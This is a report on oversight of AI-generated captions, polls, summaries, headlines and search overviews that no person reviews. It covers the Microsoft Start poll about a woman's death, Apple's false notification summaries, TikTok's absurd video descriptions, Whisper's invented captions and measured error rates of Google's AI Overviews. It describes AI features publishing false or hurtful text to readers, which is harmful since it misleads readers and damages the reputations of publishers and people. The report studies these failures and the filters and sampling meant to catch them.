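# Oversight of AI-generated captions, polls, summaries and recommendations that no one reviews

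## What these features are and why no one reads each output

Many websites and apps now publish short texts that a language model wrote and no employee read first. A shopper sees a summary above a product's reviews, a subscriber to a streaming service sees a line explaining why the service recommends a film, and someone reading the news sees a headline that the newspaper didn't write. This report calls each of these items, for example a single headline or poll, an artifact. A large service may publish millions of artifacts a day, and most draw no comment. Occasionally one goes badly wrong in public, as happened in October 2023 with a poll on Microsoft Start, Microsoft's news site and app.

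Microsoft had a licence to republish Guardian articles. One of them reported that Lilie James, a 21-year-old water polo coach, had died with serious head injuries at a school in Sydney. Next to the article, Microsoft Start displayed a poll labelled "Insights from AI". *How Microsoft is making a mess of the news*, a CNN report by O'Sullivan and Gordon, quotes the poll's question: "What do you think is the reason behind the woman's death?" The options were murder, accident and suicide.

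Readers were disgusted, and many blamed the wrong party. One wrote that the author should be ashamed, according to The New York Times' *Microsoft Criticized for Embedding ‘Crass’ A.I. Poll Beside News Article* (2023). MediaPost's *AI Ire* reports that another wanted the reporter fired, although the reporter had nothing to do with the poll. Some commenters attacked the Guardian's journalists by name. The poll's label was visible but did not identify whose AI had supplied the insights, and the poll sat beside a Guardian story.

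The poll stayed up for four days. Readers must have objected almost at once, because The Verge's *Microsoft AI inserted a distasteful poll into a news report* (2023), published on October 31, mentions upset comments that were already five days old. Microsoft took the poll down on the Monday, after the Guardian contacted the company, and then switched off its polls on all news articles. The Guardian's chief executive also wrote to Microsoft's president to demand that the company accept responsibility.

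These polls exist because they hold readers' attention, which makes them more likely to respond to advertisements. An article in The Conversation points out that a poll on the likely result would have been harmless beside a story about an upcoming match. This poll invited strangers to vote on how a young woman had died. It was a tail failure, which is a rare output far worse than the feature's typical error, in this case a pointless poll.

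### From trigger to publication

Microsoft gave CNN few specifics about its automation, but other companies have described theirs in some detail, and the designs are similar enough to generalize about.

An event, such as the arrival of an article, video or message, triggers these features without anyone asking for a result. *End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale* (Boytsov, DeGenova and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the online retailer Wayfair that is triggered by a product's tenth customer review. The system writes a new summary whenever the number of new reviews reaches 10% of the existing count, so a product with 200 reviews gets its next summary at 220.

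The trigger fills in a fixed prompt. Wayfair's template has slots for the product's category, up to five aspects that customers often mention (such as comfort or assembly) and the reviews, followed by a request for a brief summary. The wording around the slots is the same for a mattress as for a blender. Someone wrote it once, with some examples in mind, and will never see most of the material that fills the slots. The software then sends the completed prompt to a model, in Wayfair's case Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and gets back 300 to 500 characters of text.

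Automatic filters run next, or sometimes before the model call. *Using item recommendations and LLMs in marketing email titles* (Jobson, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Japanese marketplace Mercari used a model to write the titles of marketing emails. Software picks items to recommend to each user and discards any whose name contains a word from a list of sensitive terms that staff update weekly. The model then writes a title for the remaining items, and the email goes out.

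Netflix has a more elaborate filter for the short texts that explain its recommendations. A judge model, a language model that labels another system's outputs as acceptable or failing, checks each explanation before any subscriber can see it. If the judge rejects a draft, the generating model receives the judge's stated reason and tries again. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system allows three retries and drops any explanation that still fails. More than three quarters of the explanations passed within that limit.

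Outputs that pass the filters are published without human review. In all three systems, people write the prompt and the word list, and they read only a sample of the outputs. Mercari's staff checked 1,000 trial titles by hand before running an experiment on more than a million users, half of whom received titles from the model. Wayfair's annotators checked 341 summaries before a test that covered 493,208 products, or about one summary for every 1,450 products.

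Chatbot users in effect review the output made for them, imperfectly but immediately. They know what they asked and have some idea of what a good answer would look like, so if the reply misses the point they can say so, and the model tries again. The people who saw the Microsoft poll hadn't asked for anything. They could not see the prompt or reply to the model, and they could object only in the comment section under somebody else's article. A poor chatbot answer also tends to reach one person, whereas a single caption or poll can reach everyone who opens the page. Netflix generates its explanations per title, not per subscriber, so many people may read the same sentence.

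### The cost of reading everything

Having a person check every output after the filter and before publication would take a great deal of labor. For illustration, if a service publishes 10 million outputs a day and a reviewer needs 20 seconds for each, the review would take about 55,600 hours of work every day.

10,000,000 × 20 seconds = 200,000,000 seconds ≈ 55,600 hours

55,600 hours ÷ 8 hours per shift ≈ 6,900 people

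That is 6,900 people working without breaks every day of the year on one small feature. Social Media Today reports that TikTok had 3,738 human moderators for the whole European Union in the first half of 2026, serving 189 million monthly users. Even in October 2024, before TikTok cut that workforce, it had 6,354. Microsoft's news portal employed more than 800 editors in 2018, before it laid off many of them and told some that automation would replace them. If 800 editors had done nothing but check artifacts at this pace, they would have covered about 1.15 million a day, a little over a tenth of the total.

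Full review would also take longer than twenty seconds per output. That may be enough time to see that a poll about a death is grotesque, but it is far too short to check whether a summary is true, because the reviewer has to read what the model read. The 341 products in Wayfair's check had about 50,000 reviews, or roughly 147 each. At 124 characters a review, the average in the data that Wayfair released, a reviewer would have to read some 3,000 words per product, which takes more than ten minutes, to check one short paragraph of output. At ten minutes each, 10 million artifacts would occupy about 208,000 people.

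Human review is also expensive relative to the output. At an assumed wage of 15 dollars an hour, 20 seconds of a reviewer's time costs a little over 8 cents. Netflix spends a few thousand dollars a week running models that write, judge and revise hundreds of thousands of explanations, or roughly one cent each. Even a quick human check would cost several times as much as producing the explanation, and a product manager who had to pay for it would probably not launch the feature. Kong and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard but say it is "not feasible at this volume".

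A company can make review more manageable by generating fewer outputs and showing each to more people, as Netflix does, or by sending only the riskiest to a reviewer, if it can identify them. Much of the output still goes unread either way.

### Low salience

The cost of full review explains why nobody reads every artifact, but not why nobody at some companies seems to read any. Netflix's raters read about 300 explanations a week while its experiments run, with at least three people reading each one. At 20 seconds a reading, that is five hours of work. Any company able to run such a feature can spare that much time each week, so there must be another reason when nobody reads even a sample.

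These outputs go unread in large part because the features have low salience, meaning that neither their makers nor their users treat them as important enough to check closely. Shoppers don't open an app to read the title above a row of laptops, and no executive's reputation depends on it. Google told CJR for *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) that it runs tens of thousands of experiments on live traffic every year, including a recent one in which a model rewrote the headlines in search results. With that many experiments, few can get much attention from anyone senior.

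Complaints would correct for this, but few come in, often because the person with the most reason to object never sees the output. Engadget's *Instagram is generating SEO-bait headlines for its users' posts* describes sensational headlines, probably written by a model, that Instagram attached to people's posts without telling them. The headlines were in the page's code and showed up only in search results.

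Other users see the artifact but do not notice how it influences them, so they have no reason to report it. In the *First Impressions* (2026) experiment, participants who read AI summaries alongside user reviews said they trusted the reviews more. But the summary was the stronger influence about twice as often as participants ranked it that way, and it often swayed people who had marked it as unhelpful.

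When people do complain, they may complain to the wrong company. Google Discover, a news feed for phones, replaces publishers' headlines with its own. MobileSyrup (2025) found that the AI label appeared only after readers tapped "See more", and that it did not show whether a model had written the headline, the summary or both. A reader who feels misled will naturally blame the publisher, as readers did with the Guardian.

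Some companies judge these features by how users respond to them. In the live test, Wayfair judged its summaries mainly by how often shoppers added something to their cart, which rose by 0.3%. Mercari looked at whether people opened its emails and tapped on the items inside. *CARTS* (2025), which describes a system that writes titles for rows of products in an online shop, used clicks, additions to the cart and the value of sales as its live measures. Google said it kept its AI headlines in Discover because the feature "performs well for user satisfaction". By then, 9to5Google had seen the false headline "Qi2 slows older Pixels" on one of its own articles, which reported that a faster wireless charger makes little difference.

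These are reasonable measures of whether a feature is worth keeping, but they are close to useless for finding rare, severe failures. Suppose that one Wayfair summary in 100,000 is atrocious, and that every shopper who reads it leaves without adding anything to the cart. If the bad summaries get an average share of visits, the overall add-to-cart rate falls by 0.001%. Wayfair needed three weeks and nearly half a million products to detect a gain 300 times that size. A failure can even improve the results. Counting votes and comments, for example, would have made the Lilie James poll look like a success.

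Some of these features get more attention than others, and companies do sometimes take them seriously. At Mercari, seven groups, including the legal, security and AI ethics teams, reviewed the email titles before the experiment, but they examined only the prompt and a set of samples. Once the emails began to go out, Mercari reported results on sends, opens, taps and purchases.

### Terms for measuring failure

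Engagement figures don't measure how often a feature goes wrong. Finding that out requires counting failures directly, and describing them takes a few terms.

The failure rate is the share of artifacts that fail by a stated definition. Wayfair's annotators found no errors in 285 of the 341 summaries they read, so if any error counts as a failure, the rate in that set was 56 out of 341, or 16%. A narrower definition of failure would give a lower rate, so a failure rate means very little without its definition.

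Nobody can check 10 million artifacts by hand, so reviewers have to estimate the number of failures from a sample. In a probability sample, every item has a known, non-zero chance of selection. If a computer picks 1,000 of the day's 10 million artifacts at random, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being picked. The angry comments under the Lilie James story were evidence of a failure, but they were not a probability sample of Microsoft's polls, because nobody knows how likely a reader is to complain about a bad poll. For a poll that hardly anyone looked at, the chance of a complaint may have been close to zero.

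Two further quantities describe how well a judge model, or any other filter, does its work. Recall is the share of true failures that it flags: a judge that catches 90 of 100 bad captions has a recall of 90%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it wrongly flags, so a judge that rejects 20 of 1,000 good captions has a false positive rate of 2%. Mercari's word screening shows how a false positive can come about. One title that it caught advertised silver carts for caregivers, because the Japanese name of the product, as written there, happens to contain the word for "stupid". (Usage varies. Kong and colleagues treat a pass as the positive result, so their "specificity" is recall in the sense given here, and their "recall" is the share of good explanations that the judge lets through.)

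A feature owner is the named person or team with the duty to watch a feature and the power to change it or switch it off. For the Microsoft Start polls, the owner would have been whoever had the job of reading those comments on the first day and could have taken the poll down that afternoon.

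## How the failures arise

Most failures of these features arise in a few ways. A model shortens a text until it means something else, or writes a description that has little to do with the source. A speech model fills a silence with words nobody spoke. Software publishes something where nothing should have appeared, or recommends a place without regard to what the place is for. These causes overlap, and companies seldom publish a diagnosis, so this report infers the cause of several cases below from what users saw.

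### Compression that changes the meaning

iPhones can summarize notifications, the short alerts that apps send to a phone's screen. The trigger, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, is "long or stacked notifications". When several alerts from one app pile up, a model condenses them into a single sentence, as MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) explains. The programmer Willison (2024), in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, understands that this is a small model running on the phone itself. If so, Apple's staff would not normally see the summaries at all. Two people who follow the same news app may also get different ones, depending on which alerts have piled up.

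In December 2024, Apple's AI news summary feature condensed a BBC News alert to "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the suspect in the murder of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The summary carried the BBC's logo, according to Straight Arrow's *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines*, and the BBC complained to Apple. MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024) reports that the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders urged Apple to disable the feature.

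Willison gives a second example. The New York Times sent out a headline about the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, and the iPhone version read "Netanyahu arrested". A shortened statement is safe only if the original implies it. A warrant implies that a court wants someone arrested, but not that anyone has made the arrest, so dropping the word "warrant" turned a true report into a false and more newsworthy one. Tom's Guide's *Apple Intelligence caught spewing false news headlines again* describes a similar error, in which a summary said the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship when he had only reached the final.

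News alerts are hard for this kind of software to summarize because an editor has already removed most of the spare words. A model can drop whole paragraphs from a long article and still be right, but most of the words in a ten-word alert are needed to establish who did what and whether it has happened yet. heise's *AI summaries reactivated* argues that the basic problem is a shortage of information, since the model can't look inside the news app or follow the link. That is probably right for cryptic alerts, but it doesn't explain the Netanyahu summary. The headline was about a warrant, so the model had the information it needed but dropped it.

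The AI headlines in Google Discover have the same problem. In late 2025 they were about four words long, according to PC Gamer's *Google's toying with nonsense AI-made headlines on articles like ours*. The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed* compares some of them with the originals. Ars Technica had warned readers not to expect Valve's Steam Machine, a gaming computer, to be priced like a console, but Google's headline was "Steam Machine price revealed". Another article reported that one AMD graphics card had outsold a whole series of Nvidia cards at a German retailer. Google shortened this to "AMD GPU tops Nvidia", a far broader claim because it omits the retailer. In January 2026, Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* found that many of the headlines still misrepresented their stories.

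Apple first responded to the complaints by promising a better label. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion* (2025) quotes a statement that an update would "further clarify" when a text was a summary. The errors continued the following week, when a summary of Washington Post alerts falsely reported the firing of Pete Hegseth and the confirmation of Pam Bondi and Marco Rubio. On January 16, 2025, Apple announced that it was suspending summaries for news and entertainment apps but leaving them on for everything else. The feature had a button for reporting bad summaries, but Apple had not disclosed how many reports it received, according to MacRumors' *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines*.

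News summaries returned to the iPhone in September 2025 with iOS 26. The setting that turns them on now carries a red warning, quoted in AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26*: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." The summaries appear in italics with a special symbol, according to iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone*. The warning is accurate, but a reader who verifies a summary has to open the alerts behind it, so the summary saves no time.

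Few errors have come to light since. While iOS 26 was still in testing, heise reported a summary of five Apple News items that was more gibberish than misinformation: "Cannabis smells everywhere; Ozzy Osbourne's influence on heavy metal; smell and age intelligence". A month after the full release, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* found no reports of new controversies. Its writer used to notice about one inaccurate summary a week but could not recall any under iOS 26. The feature has probably improved, but this is weak evidence. Readers notice a false summary only when it is absurd or when they go on to read the story, so they will usually miss a plausible error. AI Forensics, a research group that ran its own tests, found other problems in Apple's summaries in 2026. The red warning was still in place in August of that year, according to *Apple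 to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News* (Pearl, 2026).

### Descriptions that do not match the source

One of Apple's errors came from adding a name rather than losing a word. "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay" was a summary of a BBC story about João Lucas Reis da Silva, who is Brazilian. Nadal is Spanish, had not come out, and appears nowhere in the article, as Tom's Guide points out. A likely explanation is that the alert described the player without naming him, and the model filled in the name of the tennis player mentioned most often in its training data. Choosing more carefully which words to keep would not have prevented this.

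In the spring of 2026, TikTok added much stranger text to videos. Its AI Overviews, which appeared when a user opened the full caption, described the video or gave some context. A BBC report, republished as Ada Derana's *TikTok scales back AI-generated video descriptions after absurd errors* (2026), traces the first posts about them to January. The overviews seem to have reached more people in late April, though still only some users in the United States and the Philippines. One described a video of the dancer Charli D'Amelio as a "collection of various blueberries with different toppings". Another described a performance by two ballroom dancers as "a person repeatedly striking their head with a rubber chicken".

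Screenshots of absurd AI output may be fake. After Google's AI Overviews went wrong in 2024, the company said in its blog post *AI Overviews* that a very large number of the screenshots in circulation were fake. There is better evidence of TikTok's errors. Business Insider found inaccurate overviews itself, and TikTok acknowledged errors and said it had identified their cause. The BBC also saw screenshots of overviews that described their videos accurately, so the feature wasn't failing every time.

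TikTok has not said what the cause was. A feature of this kind typically has to pick some frames from the video, have a model describe them in a sentence, and store that sentence so the app can show it under the right video. A fault at any of these steps produces a fluent description of the wrong thing. If the fault were in storage, each odd sentence would be a good description of some other video. But two unrelated videos, neither showing tools or violence, both got an overview about a person striking their head with a hammer, and the rubber chicken overview was nearly the same sentence with a different object. This suggests that the model falls back on a stock description when its input contains little information, although three examples are too few to confirm this.

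In May TikTok narrowed the feature, which now only suggests products similar to those in a video. *TikTok Scales Back AI Video Summaries After Generating Bizarre Errors*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classes the episode as an incident because of the misinformation and the damage to people's reputations. TikTok gave no reason for choosing products. One advantage is that software can check a suggested product against a catalogue, but there is no comparable reference for checking a description of what is happening in a video. When a video contains no product, there is also an obvious reason to show nothing.

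### Captions of words no one said

Researchers have measured the fallback to stock phrases much more carefully in speech recognition, which supplies automatic captions and transcripts. A model such as OpenAI's Whisper writes a transcript piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the sound and the words it has already written. Clear speech determines the choice, but when a recording holds only silence, music or traffic, the sound provides almost no information about what to write, and the model tends to write phrases that were common in its training data. The first words of such a phrase then make the rest more likely.

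*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) lists repeated acknowledgments, subtitle phrases, fillers and applause markers as typical results. Researchers call these hallucinations, meaning fluent text with no basis in the input. They are easy to count in silent recordings because any word in the transcript is an error.

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes a test on 4,421 real clips in which a voice activity detector, a program that tells speech from other sound, had found no speech. Every OpenAI release of Whisper in the test wrote words on all 4,421. Another model, Malaysian-turbo-v3, did so on only 8.5%, so the failure is not inevitable. In a 2025 experiment, one of OpenAI's versions wrote something on 40.3% of recordings without speech. Because the results for similar software differ so much, neither 40% nor 100% should be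 treated as a general rate. The result depends on which recordings the researchers choose and how long they are.

Recordings that do contain speech give lower rates, with an enormous range:

| Source | Recordings | Share with hallucinated text |
|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) | English benchmarks | 0.007% to 0.014% |
| *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* | Speech that mixes languages | 0.26% to 1.8% |
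| *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) | Noisy phone calls | up to 20% |
| *HALAS* (2026) | Deliberately difficult audio, labelled by people | 21.4% to 43.8% |

These sources define a hallucination differently and test different models, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. Comparisons within a single source are safer. In *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR*, Qwen3-Omni hallucinated on 0.007% of English samples and 1.778% of mixed-language ones, about 250 times as often. In the tests on phone calls, rates were likewise consistently low on a cleaner set of recordings.

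A low failure rate on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how well captions will work on home videos. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* found few failures in carefully prepared collections of speech, and only 0.41% even in GigaSpeech, where failures seemed more likely. It attributes the GigaSpeech result to the recordings having already been cut to the parts where people talk. Users don't cut the pauses and background music from a birthday video before they upload it. But these tests cover models, not finished caption features. A company that first runs a voice activity detector, and sends only the speech to the model, should do considerably better.

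### Features that cannot write nothing

Whisper's output on silent clips and Microsoft's poll about the death of Lilie James were bad largely because they should not have been generated at all. Microsoft has not published the prompt behind its polls, but it presumably told the model to write a question about the article and a few possible answers. Readers of an article about an unexplained death naturally wonder how the person died, and murder, accident and suicide are the obvious answers, so the poll was a competent response to that prompt. A better model might have phrased the poll more gracefully, but it would still have produced one.

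The mistake came earlier, in the trigger. An article's arrival only makes a poll possible, but the software treated it as a sign that a poll was wanted. Wayfair's tenth review and Apple's stack of alerts are triggers of the same type. Each relies on a count or an event, which gives no information about whether the generated text would be welcome.

A feature can leave its output blank only if its developers allow for that at several points. A rule can stop unsuitable sources before they reach the model. The prompt can tell the model to return a blank for any unsuitable source it receives, and the page has to display properly without the text. Mercari's word list and Netflix's judge model do part of this.

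Telling a model not to make errors is a poor substitute for telling it what to do when the source is too thin. One of the Apple prompts that people found in 2024 included the lines "Do not hallucinate. Do not make up factual information" (Willison, 2024). Apple has since used a more practical rule elsewhere. A test version of iOS 27 told Siri, Apple's assistant, to refuse clearly when a user asks for a summary of a web address, according to Mendes (2026) in *Apple tells Siri AI to clearly refuse requests to summarize URLs*. A refusal suits an assistant because the user is waiting for a reply. Nobody wants to read a refusal under a news story, so the equivalent there is to leave the space empty.

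Leaving the space empty usually does little harm. Suppose a news site carries 100,000 articles a day, and 2% of them concern deaths or violent crimes. Suppose also that a rule for recognizing these articles catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other articles.

2,000 sensitive articles × 95% = 1,900 polls rightly stopped, 100 missed

98,000 other articles × 1% = 980 harmless polls lost

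With this rule, the site would give up 1% of its harmless polls and avoid 1,900 that might have looked like the one beside the Guardian's story. It would still publish 100 such polls a day. Withholding a summary or AI-written headline loses even less than withholding a poll, because the app can show the original alert or the publisher's own headline instead.

### Recommendations that ignore what a place is for

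In August 2023 a Microsoft travel guide to Ottawa recommended the Ottawa Food Bank as one of 15 places for tourists to visit. The entry ended: "Life is already difficult enough. Consider going into it on an empty stomach." CTV News' *Microsoft removes article recommending 15 things to do in Ottawa* found the source of the line on the food bank's website: "Life is challenging enough. Imagine facing it on an empty stomach."

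The two versions match almost word for word. "Imagine facing it" became "Consider going into it", which is roughly synonymous. But "it" refers to life on the food bank's site and seems to refer to the food bank itself in a list of attractions, so a sentence meant to evoke sympathy for people who can't afford to eat reads as advice to arrive hungry. The food bank's chief executive, Rachael Wilson, called the message "incredibly insensitive and insulting" to the people it serves.

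It is less clear how the food bank got onto the list, because Microsoft never described how it chose the 15 places. The software may have used a directory of local places, which would include a food bank's name, address and description just as it would a museum's. If the software picked entries by those fields, or by how often people looked them up, it would not exclude a food bank unless someone added a check on what each place is for.

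Microsoft first told Fast Company that it was investigating how the guide had got through its review process, then blamed human error. In the statement that MobileSyrup printed, a spokesperson said that the guide came from "a combination of algorithmic techniques with human review" and not from a large language model. Many readers had assumed that a large language model wrote it, partly because of Microsoft's earlier layoffs of journalists, which Windows Central's *Microsoft blames human error, not AI* mentions.

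If Microsoft's account is accurate, the Ottawa guide failed despite human review, which weakens the case for review as a remedy. It is a popular one; Willison concluded from the Mangione summary that it is irresponsible to have a model summarize headlines without human review. Microsoft didn't say what the reviewer saw or how long the review took, but someone who checks a page for spelling, length and working links could easily pass a polite paragraph about a charity. A reviewer has to know to check whether the place belongs on the list.

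The guide is now old and, by Microsoft's account, not the work of a language model. A related mistake appeared in the Discover feed in December 2025, where PC Gamer found one of its articles under the title "BG3 players exploit children". BG3 is the video game Baldur's Gate 3, and the children are characters in it, but readers who don't know the abbreviation will see an accusation of a serious crime. TikTok's narrowed feature could go wrong in a similar way. Software that matches objects in a video to similar products could match flowers at a funeral to flowers for sale without detecting that the video is a memorial.

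### Why filters let most of this through

Companies commonly screen generated text with a blocklist (a list of forbidden words and phrases) or a toxicity filter (a model that scores text for things like hate and threats). Both are useful against insults and slurs. One of the Apple prompts that Willison wrote about was for an image safety filter. It listed 12 categories of unsafe text, including hate, nudity, drugs, violence and weapons, but none for text that is false or that belongs to a different source.

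A longer list would not solve this, because a filter that checks only the text must give the same text the same result every time. "Netanyahu arrested" is false beside a story about a warrant but would be accurate on the day of an arrest. "A collection of various blueberries with different toppings" would be a good caption for a video about breakfast. Whether a text fails depends on its source as well as its wording, and the filter doesn't check the source. A list like Mercari's would also have passed the Ottawa Food Bank, since neither "food" nor "bank" is a sensitive word.

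Some of the failures contain alarming words. A filter for violence or self-harm might well have stopped "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" and the overviews about hammers, but it would have reacted to those words, which also appear in accurate news. Suppose a phone shows 1,000 news summaries, of which 150 mention a killing or a suicide and only one is false, a report of a suicide that never happened. A filter that blocks all 150 catches the only failure, so its recall is 100%. It also blocks 149 of the 999 accurate summaries, a false positive rate of about 15%, and the phone's owner no longer hears about most violent events. Any company that publishes news would soon loosen such a filter.

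Whisper, a speech recognition model, often invents the same phrases, so developers can put them on a blocklist and delete them from its output. In the test on 4,421 clips without speech, 53.6% of the outputs from one version, large-v3, exactly matched a listed phrase. Deleting those would have removed about 2,370 false captions and left about 2,050. For another version, turbo, 72.1% of outputs matched.

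However, roughly 18% to 22% of outputs on clips from the same collection that did contain speech also matched the list. People do say things like "thank you", and a blocklist removes such phrases whether they were spoken or invented. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* concludes that the list works only when the developer already knows that the clip is blank. In that case, it is simpler to publish no caption. But a detector can miss faint speech, so a cautious developer might delete a phrase only when the detector finds no speech and the phrase is on the list.

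The detector helps because it analyzes the recording, which the blocklist does not. Checks on summaries and video descriptions likewise have to compare the text with the article or video, which is slower and more expensive than looking for bad words. Even a perfect comparison would not have flagged the poll about Lilie James, because the poll matched its article.

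## How often the features are wrong and what the errors do to readers

Outsiders have measured very few of these features. The best figures are for Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that have appeared at the top of many search pages since 2024. (TikTok's feature of the same name is unrelated.) Google's overviews are more prominent than most of these features, with 2 billion monthly users by July 2025. But users don't ask for them, and no employee could read each one before it appears.

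### The Oumi test

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to measure how often Google's AI overviews were right. Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, using SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers that OpenAI compiled. The Times article, republished as the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, puts accuracy at 85% in October and 91% in February, after Google had moved the feature from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

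Some of the errors are small. Google's overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened on May 11, 1986. The overview linked to a Facebook post that didn't give the date, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. In another case, Google reported no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though it linked to the hall's list of members, which includes him.

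Oumi's own account of the test is narrower than the press reports. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, explains that the 91% is based on 1,609 overviews. The other 63% of the February searches produced either no overview or one Oumi couldn't check, because its software had to find the exact passages Google's links pointed to. The unchecked overviews may well have a different error rate.

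Oumi also tested whether the linked sources supported every claim in an overview. The press reported that the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56%. In Webb's account, those percentages come from 158 questions for which Oumi had usable overviews in both rounds, and they are shares of all the overviews, including the wrong ones:

| Result | October 2025 | February 2026 |
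|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

Among correct answers only, the share rose from 42% (37 out of 89) to 60% (56 out of 94). That is still a large increase, and it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with 158 questions. Full support is a strict standard, though, because an overview fails if even one sentence isn't fully supported. In the larger February set, 67% of individual claims had support.

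Oddly, the newer model's answers were correct more often, but the linked pages supported them less often. Webb suggests that models trained to reason at length may also make up more information. Another possible explanation is that Gemini 3 could answer more questions correctly without the linked pages. Oumi can't test this because Google doesn't disclose what text it gives the model.

Software did nearly all the grading. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared each overview with the known answer, and an unreleased Oumi model called HallOumi++ checked the linked passages for support. When people at Oumi reviewed the grading of 25 accurate overviews, they found few mistakes. The older, public HallOumi did less well in *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), which compared it with human coders on 100 statements from health overviews. The model and the coders agreed on 81, and in 16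 of the 19 disagreements the coders found support that the model had missed. If HallOumi++ is similarly strict, Oumi has overstated the share of unsupported claims. Oumi also sells tools for building models like HallOumi++, which is a reason to want outside checks of its results.

### Benchmark questions and real searches

Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and that its questions don't reflect what people search for.

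The first objection is probably minor. Google prefers a fact-checked version with about a quarter of the questions, but Webb replies that each Gemini model's scores on the two sets are within about 3 percentage points of each other. Even so, a difference of 3 points would be a third of a 9% error rate.

The second objection is stronger. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that SimpleQA contains only questions that at least one AI model failed in a preliminary test. OpenAI also designed the set for models without internet access. Real searches include many easy questions, and many searches aren't questions at all, such as the name of a shop or a football team. Choosing questions for their difficulty probably made Google look worse than it is.

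Other features of the test could make Google look more accurate. A SimpleQA question has one short answer, which some web page usually states, whereas someone asking about a rash needs several pieces of advice that fit together. Oumi also counted an overview as correct if it got the requested fact right, so an overview with the right year and three false details would pass. Accuracy on real searches could therefore be higher or lower than 91%. SimpleQA is not a probability sample of those searches, and adding more questions of the same type wouldn't make it one.

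Google's published tests don't supply the missing evidence. In one, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time, but it was working without the search engine, and Google says the overviews do better. Oumi also didn't study whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary search results, a question raised in The Decoder, since web pages contain errors too. A company deciding whether to keep such a feature would need that comparison as well as the error rate.

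### Tens of millions of errors an hour

The most widely repeated figure from the Times article is that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The calculation starts from the more than 5 trillion searches that Google handles in a year:

5 trillion searches × 9% = 450 billion errors a year

450 billion ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 51 million errors an hour

This holds only if every search produces an overview, and some don't. In *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, Chandler (2026) assumes that half of searches do and gets 225 billion errors a year, or about 26 million an hour. TechSpot gets 57 million an hour by rounding the error rate up to 10% and assuming that every search produces an overview.

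The share of searches that return an overview isn't public, and it depends heavily on what people type. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches and got overviews on 13.7% of them, but on 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Agnoli and colleagues entered thousands of detailed health questions and got an overview 96.4% of the time. The table shows how much the hourly total changes with the assumptions. The 2% error rate in the last row is invented, to show what would happen if real searches were much easier than SimpleQA.

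| Searches with an overview | Error rate | Errors an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (as TechSpot assumes) | 10% | 57 million |
| 100% | 9% | 51 million |
| 50% (as Chandler assumes) | 9% | 26 million |
| 13.7% (trending searches in Xu and colleagues) | 9% | 7 million |
| 13.7% | 2% | 1.6 million |

All these estimates are large, but the highest is about 36 times the lowest. At a 9% error rate, Google would have to show overviews on roughly 40% of searches to reach even 20 million errors an hour. "Millions an hour" is a reasonable guess, but "tens of millions" depends on an assumption about how often overviews appear, which nobody outside Google can check.

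### One claim in nine

Xu and colleagues avoided the benchmark problem by using real searches. From March 13 to April 21, 2026, their software collected the queries trending in the United States in 19 categories. It entered each one in a browser with no history and saved any overview that appeared, 7,583 in all, along with the text of the pages it cited. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into single factual claims, about 13 per overview, and compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages.

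Of the 98,020 checkable claims, 11.0% lacked support. This included 7.0% that appeared in none of the cited pages, for example a claim that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on the ticketing site AXS. Another 2.7% contradicted a cited page. One overview said that Artemis II orbits the Moon, although a page it cited said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other.

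An unsupported claim may still be true. AXS, for example, may well have been selling those tickets. The 2.7% that contradicted a source is closer to a count of errors, though the source could be wrong instead. In the health overviews that Agnoli and colleagues graded, support and accuracy were almost uncorrelated (0.01), and overviews with no citations scored about as well as the rest. Support matters mainly because it lets readers check an answer.

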